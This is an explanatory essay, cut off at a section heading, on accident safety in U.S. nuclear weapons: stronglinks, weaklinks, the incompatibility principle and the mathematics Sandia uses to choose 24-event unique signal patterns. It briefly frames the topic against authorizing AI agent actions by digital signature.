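# Unique signals and the incompatibility principle in nuclear weapon safety, and whether cryptographic authorization of AI actions can match them

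## Accident safety in nuclear weapons and the job of the unique signal

A unique signal is a long, engineered sequence of simple electrical events that unlocks a stronglink, a safety device inside a United States nuclear weapon. The stronglink keeps firing energy away from the parts that make the weapon explode, and it should open only for that sequence. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of American weapons, developed the idea in the early 1970s. They wanted an input that a fire, a lightning strike or a crushed cable would practically never produce. Designers of AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, now have the related problem of ensuring that a dangerous action goes ahead only when somebody with authority has ordered it. One proposed solution is the digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private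 key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. To give comparable protection, signatures would have to guard against accidents, which were the weapon engineers' main concern.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its Nuclear Matters Handbook, sets two basic requirements. A weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and it must never detonate in any other circumstances. These requirements are in tension, since every feature that makes a weapon harder to set off by accident is one more thing that has to work when the weapon is used. They also call for different ways of thinking, because reliability engineers focus on what must work while safety engineers focus on how things fail. "Never" covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, but the measures that stop unauthorized people from using a weapon have a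 separate name, use control, and the unique signal is not one of them.

### Why the older safety devices worried engineers

Crews kept the first nuclear weapons safe by storing a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserting it at the last moment, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the chemical high explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until it was assembled. But a surprise attack would not leave time for assembly, and nobody can realistically insert a capsule into a warhead during missile flight (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). From the late 1950s the United States fielded "sealed-pit" weapons,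 with the nuclear core (the pit) built in at the factory. After that, preventing an accidental nuclear explosion largely meant keeping electrical energy away from the detonators.

The devices that did this in the 1950s were switches with an air gap between their contacts. According to Plummer and Greenwood, most were driven by direct-current motors running on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, and others drew energy from the conditions of delivery, such as a missile's acceleration. Engineers also spaced circuit paths widely and kept critical cables apart. They then calculated the odds of an accidental detonation by assuming that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit.

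Some of those assumptions had no technical basis. A short to ground may disable nothing and instead cause further, more dangerous damage. Charred insulation and burned circuit boards conduct electricity unpredictably, and a fire can fairly easily put 28 volts across the terminals of a safety switch, which was enough to operate many of the old switches. The analysts also modeled one kind of damage at a time, while a real crash can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray current. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) adds that designers should assume these occur in the worst possible order. Plummer and Greenwood argue that engineers had been relying on the effects of the accident, such as melting solder, to keep the weapon safe, when they should have built a device to do so.

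The other worry was that a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped by its crew. This happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961, when the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, separated from the aircraft as it broke up. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) uses a Sandia analysis written the next month to describe what happened to each bomb. On the first, the break-up pulled the lanyards that withdrew the safing pins, including those on the generator that supplied the bomb's electric power. Its parachute opened, and it went through the rest of its normal arming sequence before landing almost intact. It did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was at "safe." The second bomb fell without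 a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. Its switch had also been at "safe," but the impact turned the indicator drum to "armed." The impact also wrecked the switch contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (covered on the memo's release in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, 2013). Jones counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as having failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), but "failed" is slightly misleading because devices meant to respond to a drop did so. The arm/safe switch also worked as designed. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the switch was defective, though the National Security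 Archive notes that the same type had failed in other incidents. It is much better evidence that the other devices gave almost no protection in a crash that resembled a bombing run, and that a stray low voltage might have moved the last barrier. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense at the time of the accident, later said that a catastrophe had been avoided because two wires failed to cross.

### The requirements of 1968

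In March 1968, less than two months after another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, the Pentagon set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. Carl Walske, chairman of its Military Liaison Committee, sent them to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building the weapons. The text, which Wolfgang reproduces, limits the chance to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal environments.

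A normal environment is one in which the military expects the weapon to be fully reliable. The Department of Defense gives the example of a container dropped from up to two inches. In an abnormal environment, such as an aircraft crash, a shipboard fire, a lightning strike or a bullet impact, the weapon no longer needs to work, but it must stay safe.

The one-in-a-million figure is the limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had involved one weapon exactly at the limit, the chance of a detonation in any of the 32 would have been about 1 in 31,000. The clean record is weak evidence that the weapons met the requirement, because weapons a thousand times more likely to detonate than it allows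 would still have had about a 97% chance of getting through 32 such accidents without a detonation.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, 2026, keeps both limits, one in a billion per weapon lifetime and one in a million "per credible NW accident or exposure to abnormal environments," where NW means nuclear weapon. It defines a nuclear detonation as any near-instantaneous release of nuclear energy equal to four or more pounds of TNT. Walske's limits applied until the weapon received its "prearm signal," which in 1968 meant the acceleration of launch. The current limits apply until it receives its "enabling input stimuli," which the department defines to include unique signals. The limits no longer apply once the right signal has arrived, so safety depends heavily on that signal arriving only when someone intends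 it to.

The other change is the word "credible." Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, observes that the word, unlike the number, is not exact, so analysts can calculate only against threats they have chosen to assume. The order itself states that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can give.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia responded with an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Its designers gave up on predicting how a whole damaged weapon would behave and set out to make a small part of it respond predictably, whatever the rest did in a fire. They worked from three principles.

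Designers first isolate the parts that a nuclear detonation requires by placing them inside an exclusion region, a volume whose barrier keeps out energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, because firing energy has to get in when the President orders the weapon's use. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called a stronglink. This rugged mechanical device keeps the energy path blocked through shock, heat and high voltage, up to specified limits.

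The incompatibility principle requires the input that opens the gate to be unlike anything the weapon's surroundings supply by chance. This rules out 28 volts from the aircraft. Sandia chose the unique signal as the input.

Inoperability is needed because every barrier eventually fails. Designers put a weaklink in the firing path, a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and that fails irreversibly at a lower level of abuse than the stronglink can withstand. The weaklink is often the capacitor that stores the firing energy, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the two parts to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before the lock softens. The comparison holds only if both parts are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of stronglinks, the capacitor was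 not always close to the stronglink, and certain local hot spots could defeat the stronglink before the capacitor failed.

### Two subsystems, each better than one in a thousand

Cooper recounts that Sandia's engineers judged a single safety device unable to achieve a failure probability of one in a million per accident. They decided on two separate subsystems for abnormal environments, each with its own stronglink and unique signal, and each meant to have a failure probability significantly below one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the probabilities multiply (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). The one-in-a-billion limit for normal conditions follows the same logic but counts a third subsystem, which designers assume an accident will destroy or bypass.

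Testing was a large part of the reason. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million device would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever use. The usual statistical rule requires even more. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, which is three million for one in a million and three thousand for one in a thousand. Even three thousand is a lot of parts to burn and crush, and Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. The safety case for each subsystem therefore has to rest heavily on simple physical properties, such as a melting point, and on tight control of manufacturing.

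Cooper warns that multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each stronglink fails in one accident in a thousand, but in a tenth of the cases where the first fails, the same cause also breaks the second. The chance that both fail is then one in ten thousand, a hundred times the limit. Designers generally guard against shared causes by using two different types of mechanism with unrelated patterns. They would also like separate weaklinks, but Plummer and Greenwood admit that weapons do not always have them, partly for lack of room.

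### The unique signal and where it came from

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) defines the signal's purpose as unambiguously communicating an intent to detonate from the source device, where the signal enters the system, to the stronglink in the weapon. A modern unique signal consists of 24 events, sent one at a time, each either type A or type B. Safety depends on the order of the events, called the pattern, and in most stronglinks a single wrong event locks the mechanism in its safe position. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. Unlike a password, it doesn't need to be secret, because it protects against accidents such as fires and short circuits. Typically one stronglink opens for a signal of human intent and the other for a signal that the weapon is on its proper trajectory. Spray and Cooper want an accident to be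 much less likely to imitate the signal than to break the stronglink by force, so that the signal accounts for very little of each subsystem's one-in-a-thousand failure allowance.

Several people developed the unique signal. In 1968 Jack Howard, an executive vice president at Sandia, formed an independent group to assess weapon safety, and Stan Spray led its study of abnormal environments. Spray and Arlin Cooper date the work that led to the unique signal to the early 1970s and credit Spray, Wally Crammond and Jay Grear with significant early contributions. Curt Mueller wrote the first draft of what became Spray and Cooper's 1993 report. Cooper later named Spray, Mueller, Crammond and Grear as the main contributors to the mathematics. The new intent stronglink also changed the aircraft, since, according to Sandia's *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, it led to a unique signal pattern that traveled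 from the cockpit to the weapon.

Weapons already in service were harder to fix. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be retired or refitted. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that Sandia staff made the case with a display board of burned and crushed weapon parts, and that some defense officials reacted angrily. A formal review of the stockpile in the same decade found that for some accident conditions nobody could calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted the recommendations for change in principle. Nearly twenty years later, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no unique-signal stronglinks, because their firing systems had no space for them. The Department of Defense now states that every American warhead meets the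 safety criteria, though not every type has every available safety feature.

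## What the incompatibility principle claims

The signal that opens a stronglink usually travels along a wire from the aircraft or missile, and in a crash that wire may touch anything that holds a charge. Spray and Cooper consider it impractical to isolate the lines that operate the device from every electrical source in an accident. They therefore assume that stray electricity will reach the stronglink, and look for an input that stray electricity would be very unlikely to produce.

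Donnell defines incompatibility broadly, as "the use of energy or information that will not be duplicated inadvertently." An unusual form of energy is the simpler option. Wolfgang, for example, warns designers against using 440-volt three-phase power as an enabling signal because it is a common commercial supply. The unique signal relies on information instead, so its electricity can be ordinary. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, classes it as "information incompatibility." In Spray and Cooper's simplest example, the two types of event are short and long pulses of the same 28 volts that operated many older switches. But a steady 28 volts would supply one event at most, and the stronglink requires 24 in the right order.

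### "Unknown and unknowable"

The channel is everything between the source device and the stronglink. It may be a plain wire or include several computers. When an accident damages the channel, the order of the conductors in a cable, the choice of materials, the layout of a circuit board and the algorithms in a program all make some responses more likely than others. For example, an energized wire swinging between two contacts could send A, B, A, B for as long as it swung.

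To discover all these tendencies, engineers would have to design, analyze, test and control every component as strictly as they do the stronglink. Spray and Cooper judge this prohibitively expensive even for the first version of a system, and every later modification would add to the work. They call the missing information "unknown and unknowable," meaning unknowable in practice.

A 1964 accident at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana illustrates the difficulty. On December 8, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway, struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. Wolfgang points out that the bombs went through extreme cold and then intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated.

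Spray and Cooper argue that not knowing the odds of A and B is no reason to treat them as random and equally likely, because "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random." If a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody has looked at it, even odds are reasonable for any single toss. But the chance of 24 heads in a row is one half, compared with about one in 17 million for a fair coin. A damaged channel with an unknown bias may be much more like the trick coin. Brewer similarly contrasts accidents with coin tosses, dice and lotteries, which have fixed and well-defined rules.

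### Making randomness the worst case

Since designers cannot find the biases, Spray and Cooper want a signal that a fault is most likely to produce when it behaves randomly. Any bias toward regular behavior should make the correct signal less likely. They insist that designers achieve this through the choice of signal, not by assuming that accidents are random.

They require a pattern of events that changes at some steps and repeats at others. A fault can easily hold a line in one state or switch it back and forth, but it is much less likely to change and repeat at the right steps. Take a pattern with twelve A events and twelve B events. A fault that produces A and B at random, with even odds, has about one chance in 17 million of matching it. A fault that produces A three times out of four gets more of the A's right, but it misses so many of the B's that its chance falls to about one in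 530 million. A fault that only alternates fails as soon as the pattern repeats an event.

If a pattern really has this property, analysts can calculate the odds that a random fault would produce it and treat the result as an upper limit, without knowing what the damaged channel would do. Spray and Cooper conclude that nobody has to design, analyze or test the channel for accidents. Only the source device and the stronglink must respond predictably in a fire or a crash. This exemption applies only if the channel passes events one at a time and stores no information about the pattern. It still saves a lot of work when the channel runs through an aircraft's computers, which engineers may modify many times during a weapon's life.

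### The maze

Spray and Cooper picture the signal as a route through a maze. Each step offers two directions, one that leads on and one that leads to a dead end. There is no turning back, so a single wrong step locks the stronglink in its safe position. Each event in the signal gives the direction for the next step only. If the inputs were random, half of all faults would lock the stronglink at the first event, and only about one in a thousand would get through the first ten.

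Locking after a failure matters as much as the number of events in the pattern. If a device instead reset itself after every failure, and a fault fed it one complete random sequence per second, the chance of its opening within 30 days would be about one in seven, even with a 24-event pattern. Some stronglinks do accept a reset, because certain delivery systems have to be able to reverse the signal. Spray and Cooper write that the design of those stronglinks can only delay an accidental opening, not prevent it, and that the pattern has to be much longer.

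An accident may also produce inputs that the discriminator, the mechanism in the stronglink that checks each event, recognizes as neither A nor B. Spray and Cooper call these "non-events." They do not change the device's state, so it can still advance or lock, and designers cannot count on electrical noise to make the weapon safer.

Designers do not try to stop an accident from producing single events. A stray pulse on the last stretch of wire can count as an A or a B regardless of any protection further back, so adding protection there would gain nothing. Spray and Cooper give the example of a voice circuit that becomes connected to the stronglink's line in an accident. The discriminator would register only how long the operator held down the microphone key, and "Yes!" and "No!" could both count as short pulses. Speech contains far more information than a pulse, but the extra information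 does not affect whether the pulses arrive in the right order.

For the same reason, the range of inputs that count as an A can be broad and can even shift in an accident, but it must stay the same throughout the sequence. If a pulse counted as an A at the fourth step and as a B at the fifth, a fault that repeated one pulse could supply both kinds of event, and the order would give little protection.

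### Three designs that Sandia rejected

Sandia's engineers examined alternatives over several years. Spray and Cooper report that only a well-chosen sequence of independent events allowed a realistic analysis of accidents. Several of the alternatives looked about as improbable on paper.

One idea from the early 1970s was the "forbidden format." Engineers would find a waveform that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used, adopt it as the signal, and publish it with a warning not to design it into anything else. They could not identify a waveform that no designer would ever want to use. The ban would also have bound only designers, and damaged equipment can produce signals that nobody designed into it. Engineers would therefore have had to show that nothing in the entire weapon system could generate the waveform while burning or crushed, an analysis that the unique signal lets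 them avoid.

Precision timing would have used just two pulses. The device would open only if the second followed the first after an exact interval, and any other interval could lock it. If the intervals in an accident were spread evenly over a wide range, a narrow enough tolerance would make a match very unlikely. But the intervals in a real weapon system depend on the details of many components, and one component might produce the interval that opens the device every time. Even a thorough survey that found no such component would be out of date after the next modification.

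The third proposal used parallel inputs, with pulses arriving on separate lines in a set order. Ten lines allow 3,628,800 possible orders, but if a flat cable happened to carry the ten conductors in the set order, a live wire dragged across it would touch them in sequence. Designers could easily avoid that order in the stronglink's terminals, but not in every cable leading to it. Each pulse in such a signal has only one possible successor, so Spray and Cooper's formula for the most unfavorable kind of fault gives a probability of 1.

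Spray and Cooper call the common weakness a "single-situation catastrophic vulnerability," meaning that one unlucky condition somewhere in the system could produce the whole signal. Randomness is then far from the worst case, and the engineers must again search the channel for that condition. A unique signal would have the same weakness if a single action could release many of its events together, so each event must be sent separately.

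### Isolation, secrecy, length and reliability

Incompatibility allows a connection that isolation would block, and relies on stray inputs not matching the required signal. Spray and Cooper use isolation both around the exclusion region and at the source, where the pattern should be kept on a separate component, such as a plug-in memory key, until an operator inserts it. Incompatibility protects the channel between the source and the exclusion region.

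Sandia's engineers disagree about how to rank isolation and incompatibility. Wolfgang calls isolation "first among equals," with the other principles in support. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, writes that incompatibility "provides the context for everything else," because designers have to know what the weapon might respond to before they can decide what to keep out. In Brewer's procedure, designers first make the weapon incompatible with everything except the intended inputs, then isolate whatever still responds to stray energy. Where the isolation would also block intended energy, they add a stronglink, which must itself be incompatible with everything except its own sequence. The disagreement is mostly one of emphasis, since isolation needs a gate that opens only for an improbable signal, and that signal is useless without the gate.

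The argument does not depend on secrecy. Spray and Cooper state that encryption adds nothing to safety in accidents, although a channel may need it for security. The forbidden format would have had to be publicized, since designers can avoid a waveform only if they know what it is.

Length alone does not make a signal improbable either. Spray and Cooper describe a device built around a commercially available stepper motor, which turns by a fixed amount when a pulse arrives on the correct one of its four input lines. Enabling the device takes 48 steps, twice the number of events in a standard unique signal. But the sequence is A, B, C, D repeated twelve times, so a circuit that pulses the four lines in rotation, as motor drive circuits ordinarily do, is certain to complete it. Additional events make the signal safer only if an accident would have to produce each correct event independently.

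The signal must also be reliable. When the President has authorized use, the correct sequence must get through, so engineers can use error-correcting codes or send an event more than once. Spray and Cooper allow both as long as the equipment handles each event separately. In their analysis, error correction widens the range of inputs that count as an A or a B but does not change the odds of the pattern occurring. Other aids to reliability are dangerous. A computer that compared the incoming events with a stored copy of the pattern could catch transmission errors, but in an accident it could also become a source of the correct signal.

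### Which threats the claim covers

No fixed pattern can be incompatible with everything, because some machine, such as the source device, can produce it every time. The claim that randomness is the worst case can therefore hold only for a limited class of faults. Spray and Cooper balance the A's and B's, singly and in pairs, which gives a bound for faults in which each event depends at most on the one before it. This balancing doesn't protect against faults in which an event depends on events further back, so they add rules based on engineering experience, such as a ban on periodic patterns. They admit that the real threat may exceed the calculated one, and they leave a margin so that the pattern could be a hundred to a thousand times easier to generate than they calculated and still be acceptable.

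Hart and White describe the approach as "mathematically assured" but list many unsolved problems in assessing the risk when a system departs from the ideal. Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that a unique signal used improperly can create a false sense of complacency. The warning seems justified, because a badly implemented signal can have the same 24 events as a good one.

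A more practical objection is that the word "credible" in the safety requirement is inexact. Brewer's 2009 slides define abnormal environments as all possible environments other than normal ones, then add that the emphasis is usually on the credible ones. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories also include an "incredible" category. The people who decide which environments belong in each category therefore also decide how strict the one-in-a-million limit is in practice.

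Severity is not a reliable guide to where they should go. According to the same Sandia slides, a very severe environment is "not necessarily the most hazardous." When Spray and Cooper worked out how long a resettable stronglink must hold out, they were more concerned about an electrical fault left uncorrected for 30 days than about a crash.

Donnell replies that the design should be safe whether or not anyone foresaw the accident, and that designers should demonstrate this without defining precise scenarios. Wolfgang likewise recommends designing to general principles because they may protect against accidents that nobody has thought of. This answer works well for the channel because the argument assumes only that events arrive one at a time and that nothing in the system already contains the pattern. Both conditions are much easier to check than a catalog of possible crashes. The answer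 works less well for the stronglink and the source device, which still have to withstand particular temperatures, impacts and voltages. Somebody has to choose those levels based on which accidents seem credible.

A standard test program cannot show that a weapon meets the numerical requirements either. In the 2018 slides, Brewer writes that Sandia instead "asserts" that it does, on the basis of first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, presents the limited testing as an advantage, since designing in passive safety features allows claims of one in a million with only limited non-nuclear testing. This is an advantage as long as the premises are true, but a small number of successful tests would probably not reveal a false one.

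Some accidents can also trigger the device that supplies the correct signal. A stronglink that opens for the weapon's trajectory gets its pattern from a device that generates or releases the pattern when it senses the right flight conditions. If an accident reproduces those conditions, as the fall of one of the Goldsboro bombs largely did, the device may send the correct pattern. In that case, it doesn't help that the pattern is unlikely to occur by chance. Spray and Cooper therefore treat both the flight conditions and the launch or release signal that starts them as critical to safety. Donnell writes that Sandia wanted a separate signal of human intent because accidents can resemble the intended flight conditions.

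The argument does not cover people who mean to send the signal. Anyone who can reach the line can send the unclassified pattern and open the stronglink. Spray and Cooper want visible seals on the source device, but these are aimed at the "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. They essentially reply that stopping the adversary is the job of use control, which is fair, but it means that very small odds of accidental generation are no evidence of security. They also warn that as soon as an authorized operator inserts the signal, that subsystem stops protecting the weapon against accidents, because nothing further down the line holds the signal back.

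## How a pattern is chosen and its odds calculated

A signal of 24 events, each an A or a B, can have any of 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 patterns. Damaged equipment may produce some patterns more often than others, so Sandia's engineers judge a pattern by the fault most likely to produce it. They can calculate how often that fault would produce the pattern for simple kinds of bias, and they use rules drawn from engineering experience for the rest.

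### Equal numbers of As and Bs

Spray and Cooper begin with a bad pattern, 23 As followed by one B. If A and B are equally likely and the events are independent, the chance of producing it is (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. If a damaged circuit instead produces an A 23 times out of 24, with the events still independent, the chance rises to (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about 1.6 in 100. An accidental match is then about 260,000 times more likely.

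Nobody knows what bias a burning aircraft would have, so what matters is the worst one. Let p be the chance that the fault produces an A at any given step, and let the pattern contain a As and b Bs. The chance of a match is

pᵃ × (1 − p)ᵇ

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = a/(a + b). The most dangerous fault therefore produces As in the same proportion as the pattern contains them. For a pattern of 23 As and one B, p = 23/24.

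With 12 As and 12 Bs, the chance of a match is [p(1 − p)]¹². The product p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when p is 1/2. The chance of a match is therefore at most (1/4)¹² = (1/2)²⁴, about 6 in 100 million, whatever the bias. The circuit that favored A by 23 to 1 would match a balanced pattern fewer than two times in 100 million billion tries.

The first design rule is therefore to use equal numbers of As and Bs. The proof assumes that the bias stays the same throughout the sequence and that no event affects another. Some memory circuits break the second assumption because they tend to hold equal numbers of the two values, a case Cooper credits to Curt Mueller. There are 2,704,156 ways to order 12 As and 12 Bs, so a fault that picked one at random would match a given balanced pattern about once in 2.7 million tries, about six times as often as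 24 fair coin flips would.

### When an event depends on the one before

The pattern ABAB, continued for 24 events, has 12 As and 12 Bs, so the limit for independent events applies to it. But a fault that alternates between A and B, like the swinging wire described earlier, will produce the whole pattern if it starts with A.

Cooper had warned about such faults in 1988. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* calls a probabilistic assessment of accidental signal generation "deceptive" because the probability depends on what else travels over the channel, and analysts often neglect dependence between events.

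To allow for the simplest form of dependence, Spray and Cooper give the fault two biases, one for what follows an A and one for what follows a B. They then count the overlapping pairs in the pattern, of which a 24-event pattern has 23. Let w be the number of times an A follows an A, x the number of times a B follows an A, y the number of times an A follows a B, and z the number of times a B follows a B. The worst fault again copies the pattern's own proportions, this time separately after each type of event. Its chance of producing the pattern is

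(w/(w+x))ʷ × (x/(w+x))ˣ × (y/(y+z))ʸ × (z/(y+z))ᶻ

where any factor with an exponent of zero counts as 1. Sandia writes the result as Pcalc. It is a maximum pattern probability, meaning the highest chance of accidental generation that any fault of the stated kind can reach. For strict alternation, x is 12, y is 11, and w and z are zero. Every factor is then 1, and so is the result.

The formula takes the first event as given. Including that event's probability would halve the answer for a balanced pattern, a difference that Spray and Cooper consider insignificant.

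The second design rule, which follows from the formula, is that the four kinds of pair should occur as close to equally often as possible. The two rules cannot both hold exactly, because equal numbers of As and Bs require an even number of events, while equal numbers of the four pairs require an odd number. Sandia makes the number of events a multiple of four and accepts that one kind of pair occurs one fewer time than the others.

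### A worked example

Cooper illustrates the calculation with an example labelled E:

ABAAAB BAAABB BBABAA BABBBA

It has 12 As and 12 Bs, and its 23 pairs divide as follows.

| | Followed by A | Followed by B |
|---|---|---|
| **After an A** | 5 | 6 |
| **After a B** | 6 | 6 |

The worst fault with a memory of one event would therefore produce an A after an A five times out of eleven, and would choose evenly after a B. The maximum pattern probability is

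(5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ × (1/2)⁶ × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 8 million. If the first event is also left to even odds, the figure is about 1 in 16 million, within 5 percent of the figure for a fair coin. For faults of this kind, then, a well-balanced pattern makes randomness very nearly the worst case, as the designers intended.

In a real fault, each event may depend on more than the one before it. After trying various forms of dependence, Cooper suggests raising the calculated probability to the power of two thirds. For pattern E this gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000, 200 times the original figure. The adjustment has roughly the same effect as counting only 16 of the 24 events. Cooper offers it as a rough guide for illustrative assessments, not a proven limit for real accidents. Even so, the adjusted figure is one fortieth of the one-in-a-thousand limit for a whole safety subsystem.

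Pattern E is also balanced in groups of three, so that each of the eight possible triples occurs two or three times. A fault in which each event depends only on the previous two could therefore produce the pattern with a probability of at most about 2.9 in 10 million, given the first two events. Sandia does not require this extra balance. Events can depend on one another in many other ways, and Cooper reports that balancing beyond pairs tends to make patterns easier to generate by straightforward computation.

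### Why two types of event beat four

Four events of four types allow 256 patterns, as do eight events of two types, so a random fault has 1 chance in 256 of matching the chosen pattern in either case. Using four types would seem to save time because the pattern needs only half as many events. Cooper compares the best pattern of each kind, ABCD for four types and ABBBABAA for two.

In ABCD each letter has only one successor. A fault that always follows A with B, B with C and C with D needs only to start in the right place, so its chance is 1/4. In ABBBABAA an A is followed once by an A and twice by a B, while a B is followed twice by each. The worst fault with a memory of one event therefore succeeds with probability

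1/2 × 1/3 × (2/3)² × (1/2)⁴ = 1/216

The two patterns are equally good against random faults, but the one with two types of event is 54 times better against this kind of dependence.

Cooper also gives longer examples, with 24 events of two types, 16 of three types and 12 of four types. The table shows the worst fault's chance of producing each pattern. For faults with a memory, this is the chance once the first one or two events have already occurred.

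| Pattern | No memory | Remembers one event | Remembers two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 events, two types | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 16 events, three types | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 1,024 |
| 12 events, four types | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 79,000 | Certain |

No pair of consecutive events occurs twice in the 12-event pattern, so a fault that stores the last two events always has enough information to determine the next one. With only two types of event, pairs must repeat, and the pattern can require a different next event when they do.

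The advantage of using two event types is less clear against faults with a memory of only one event. In the late 1980s Mueller calculated how many events a signal would need, for each number of types, to reach a given level of protection against such faults. The required number of events fell as the number of types increased to four, then rose. The case for two types therefore depends largely on faults with longer memories. Two types are also more practical, since Spray and Cooper expected extra types to shorten the signal only slightly while complicating the stronglink's mechanism.

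### The rules that the formula leaves out

Repeating the four events ABBA six times gives a pattern with 12 As, 12 Bs and the same pair counts as pattern E, so the formula gives it the same odds, 1.2 in 10 million. But a fault whose next event depends on the previous two can produce this pattern with certainty, because AB is always followed by B, BB by A, BA by A and AA by B. Any circuit with a cycle of four steps might do the same.

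Sandia therefore applies further rules, which Spray and Cooper base on observation of how equipment tends to fail. With the approximate limits that Cooper gives, they are:

- Neither type of event occurs more than four times in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. Each type also occurs on its own at least once. A limit of three in a row would have made the other rules much harder to meet.
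- No stretch of six or so events occurs twice, even with the As and Bs exchanged. Otherwise a fault that had produced part of the pattern by luck could produce more of it by repeating itself.
- No stretch of eight or so events recurs in reverse order, again with or without the exchange.
- The As and Bs are grouped differently. The number of single As should differ from the number of single Bs, the number of double As from the number of double Bs, and so on, so that a fault has to produce the two types in different ways.
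- The pattern as a whole is neither periodic nor symmetrical from end to end.

Pattern E is balanced in single events, pairs and triples, but it contains the stretch BAAABB twice, so a strict six-event limit would exclude it.

The two stronglinks in a weapon need dissimilar patterns, because a fault that produced one of two similar patterns might easily produce the other. Cooper recommends that two patterns share no stretch of about nine events, and no stretch of about five in the same position. They should also agree in at least 9 and at most 15 of the 24 positions. Too little agreement is a problem because a pattern that differs from another in every position is its inverse, and one crossed connection could turn it into the other. Spray and Cooper extend the comparison to patterns for other weapons, which the same ship or aircraft might carry.

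Spray and Cooper describe computer programs that reduce the 16.8 million possible patterns to hundreds using the numerical rules, and to tens using the others. Cooper says fewer than two dozen are usable in weapons once patterns must also be unlike each other.

People make the final choice, and experienced staff can reject a pattern "on the basis of discomfort alone." Spray and Cooper give an example of one they might reject, which alternates three As with three Bs except for two changed events. It passes every numerical rule, but a person can see at once that it is basically periodic. Mueller made the same point by asking whether someone who had disposed of three cockroaches on the kitchen floor would assume there were no others in the house. Letting staff reject patterns this way is a reasonable precaution, although outsiders can't check a feeling of discomfort as they can a count of pairs.

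### A pattern that a common circuit nearly produces

Digital equipment often contains circuits that produce random-looking sequences by a simple rule. One such circuit, a linear feedback shift register, holds a short row of bits. At each step it shifts them one place and computes a new bit from some of the old ones. Cooper uses a common five-bit version, in which each new bit is 0 if the bits three and five places earlier are the same and 1 if they differ. Starting from 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the circuit produces 31 bits before the sequence repeats.

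Cooper then considers a 24-event pattern, F, with 12 As, 12 Bs and balanced pairs. The formula gives it the same odds as pattern E, 1.2 in 10 million. It also has 12 runs (unbroken groups of one type), as many as modern patterns in service, and does about as well as they do on several other statistical tests of randomness. But if A stands for 0 and B for 1, the first 24 bits from the shift register match F everywhere except in the 23rd position, so a single error in a common five-bit circuit would produce the whole pattern.

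A test of randomness checks whether a sequence has the statistics of coin tosses, and engineers design shift registers to produce sequences with those statistics. The tests therefore cannot rule out patterns that a shift register produces easily. Cooper concludes that engineers need to use judgment as well as mathematical tests. Pattern F only partly supports this conclusion, because it contains five Bs in a row and the usual limit of four would have excluded it without any judgment.

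Cooper also found that the sum of three sine waves, sampled 24 times, reproduces one of the patterns in service. This is only a limited concern, because the waves need carefully chosen frequencies, phases and strengths, and a formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any short pattern. Still, it means that no set of rules can exclude every simple-looking source.

### Why 24 events, and why one device needed 47

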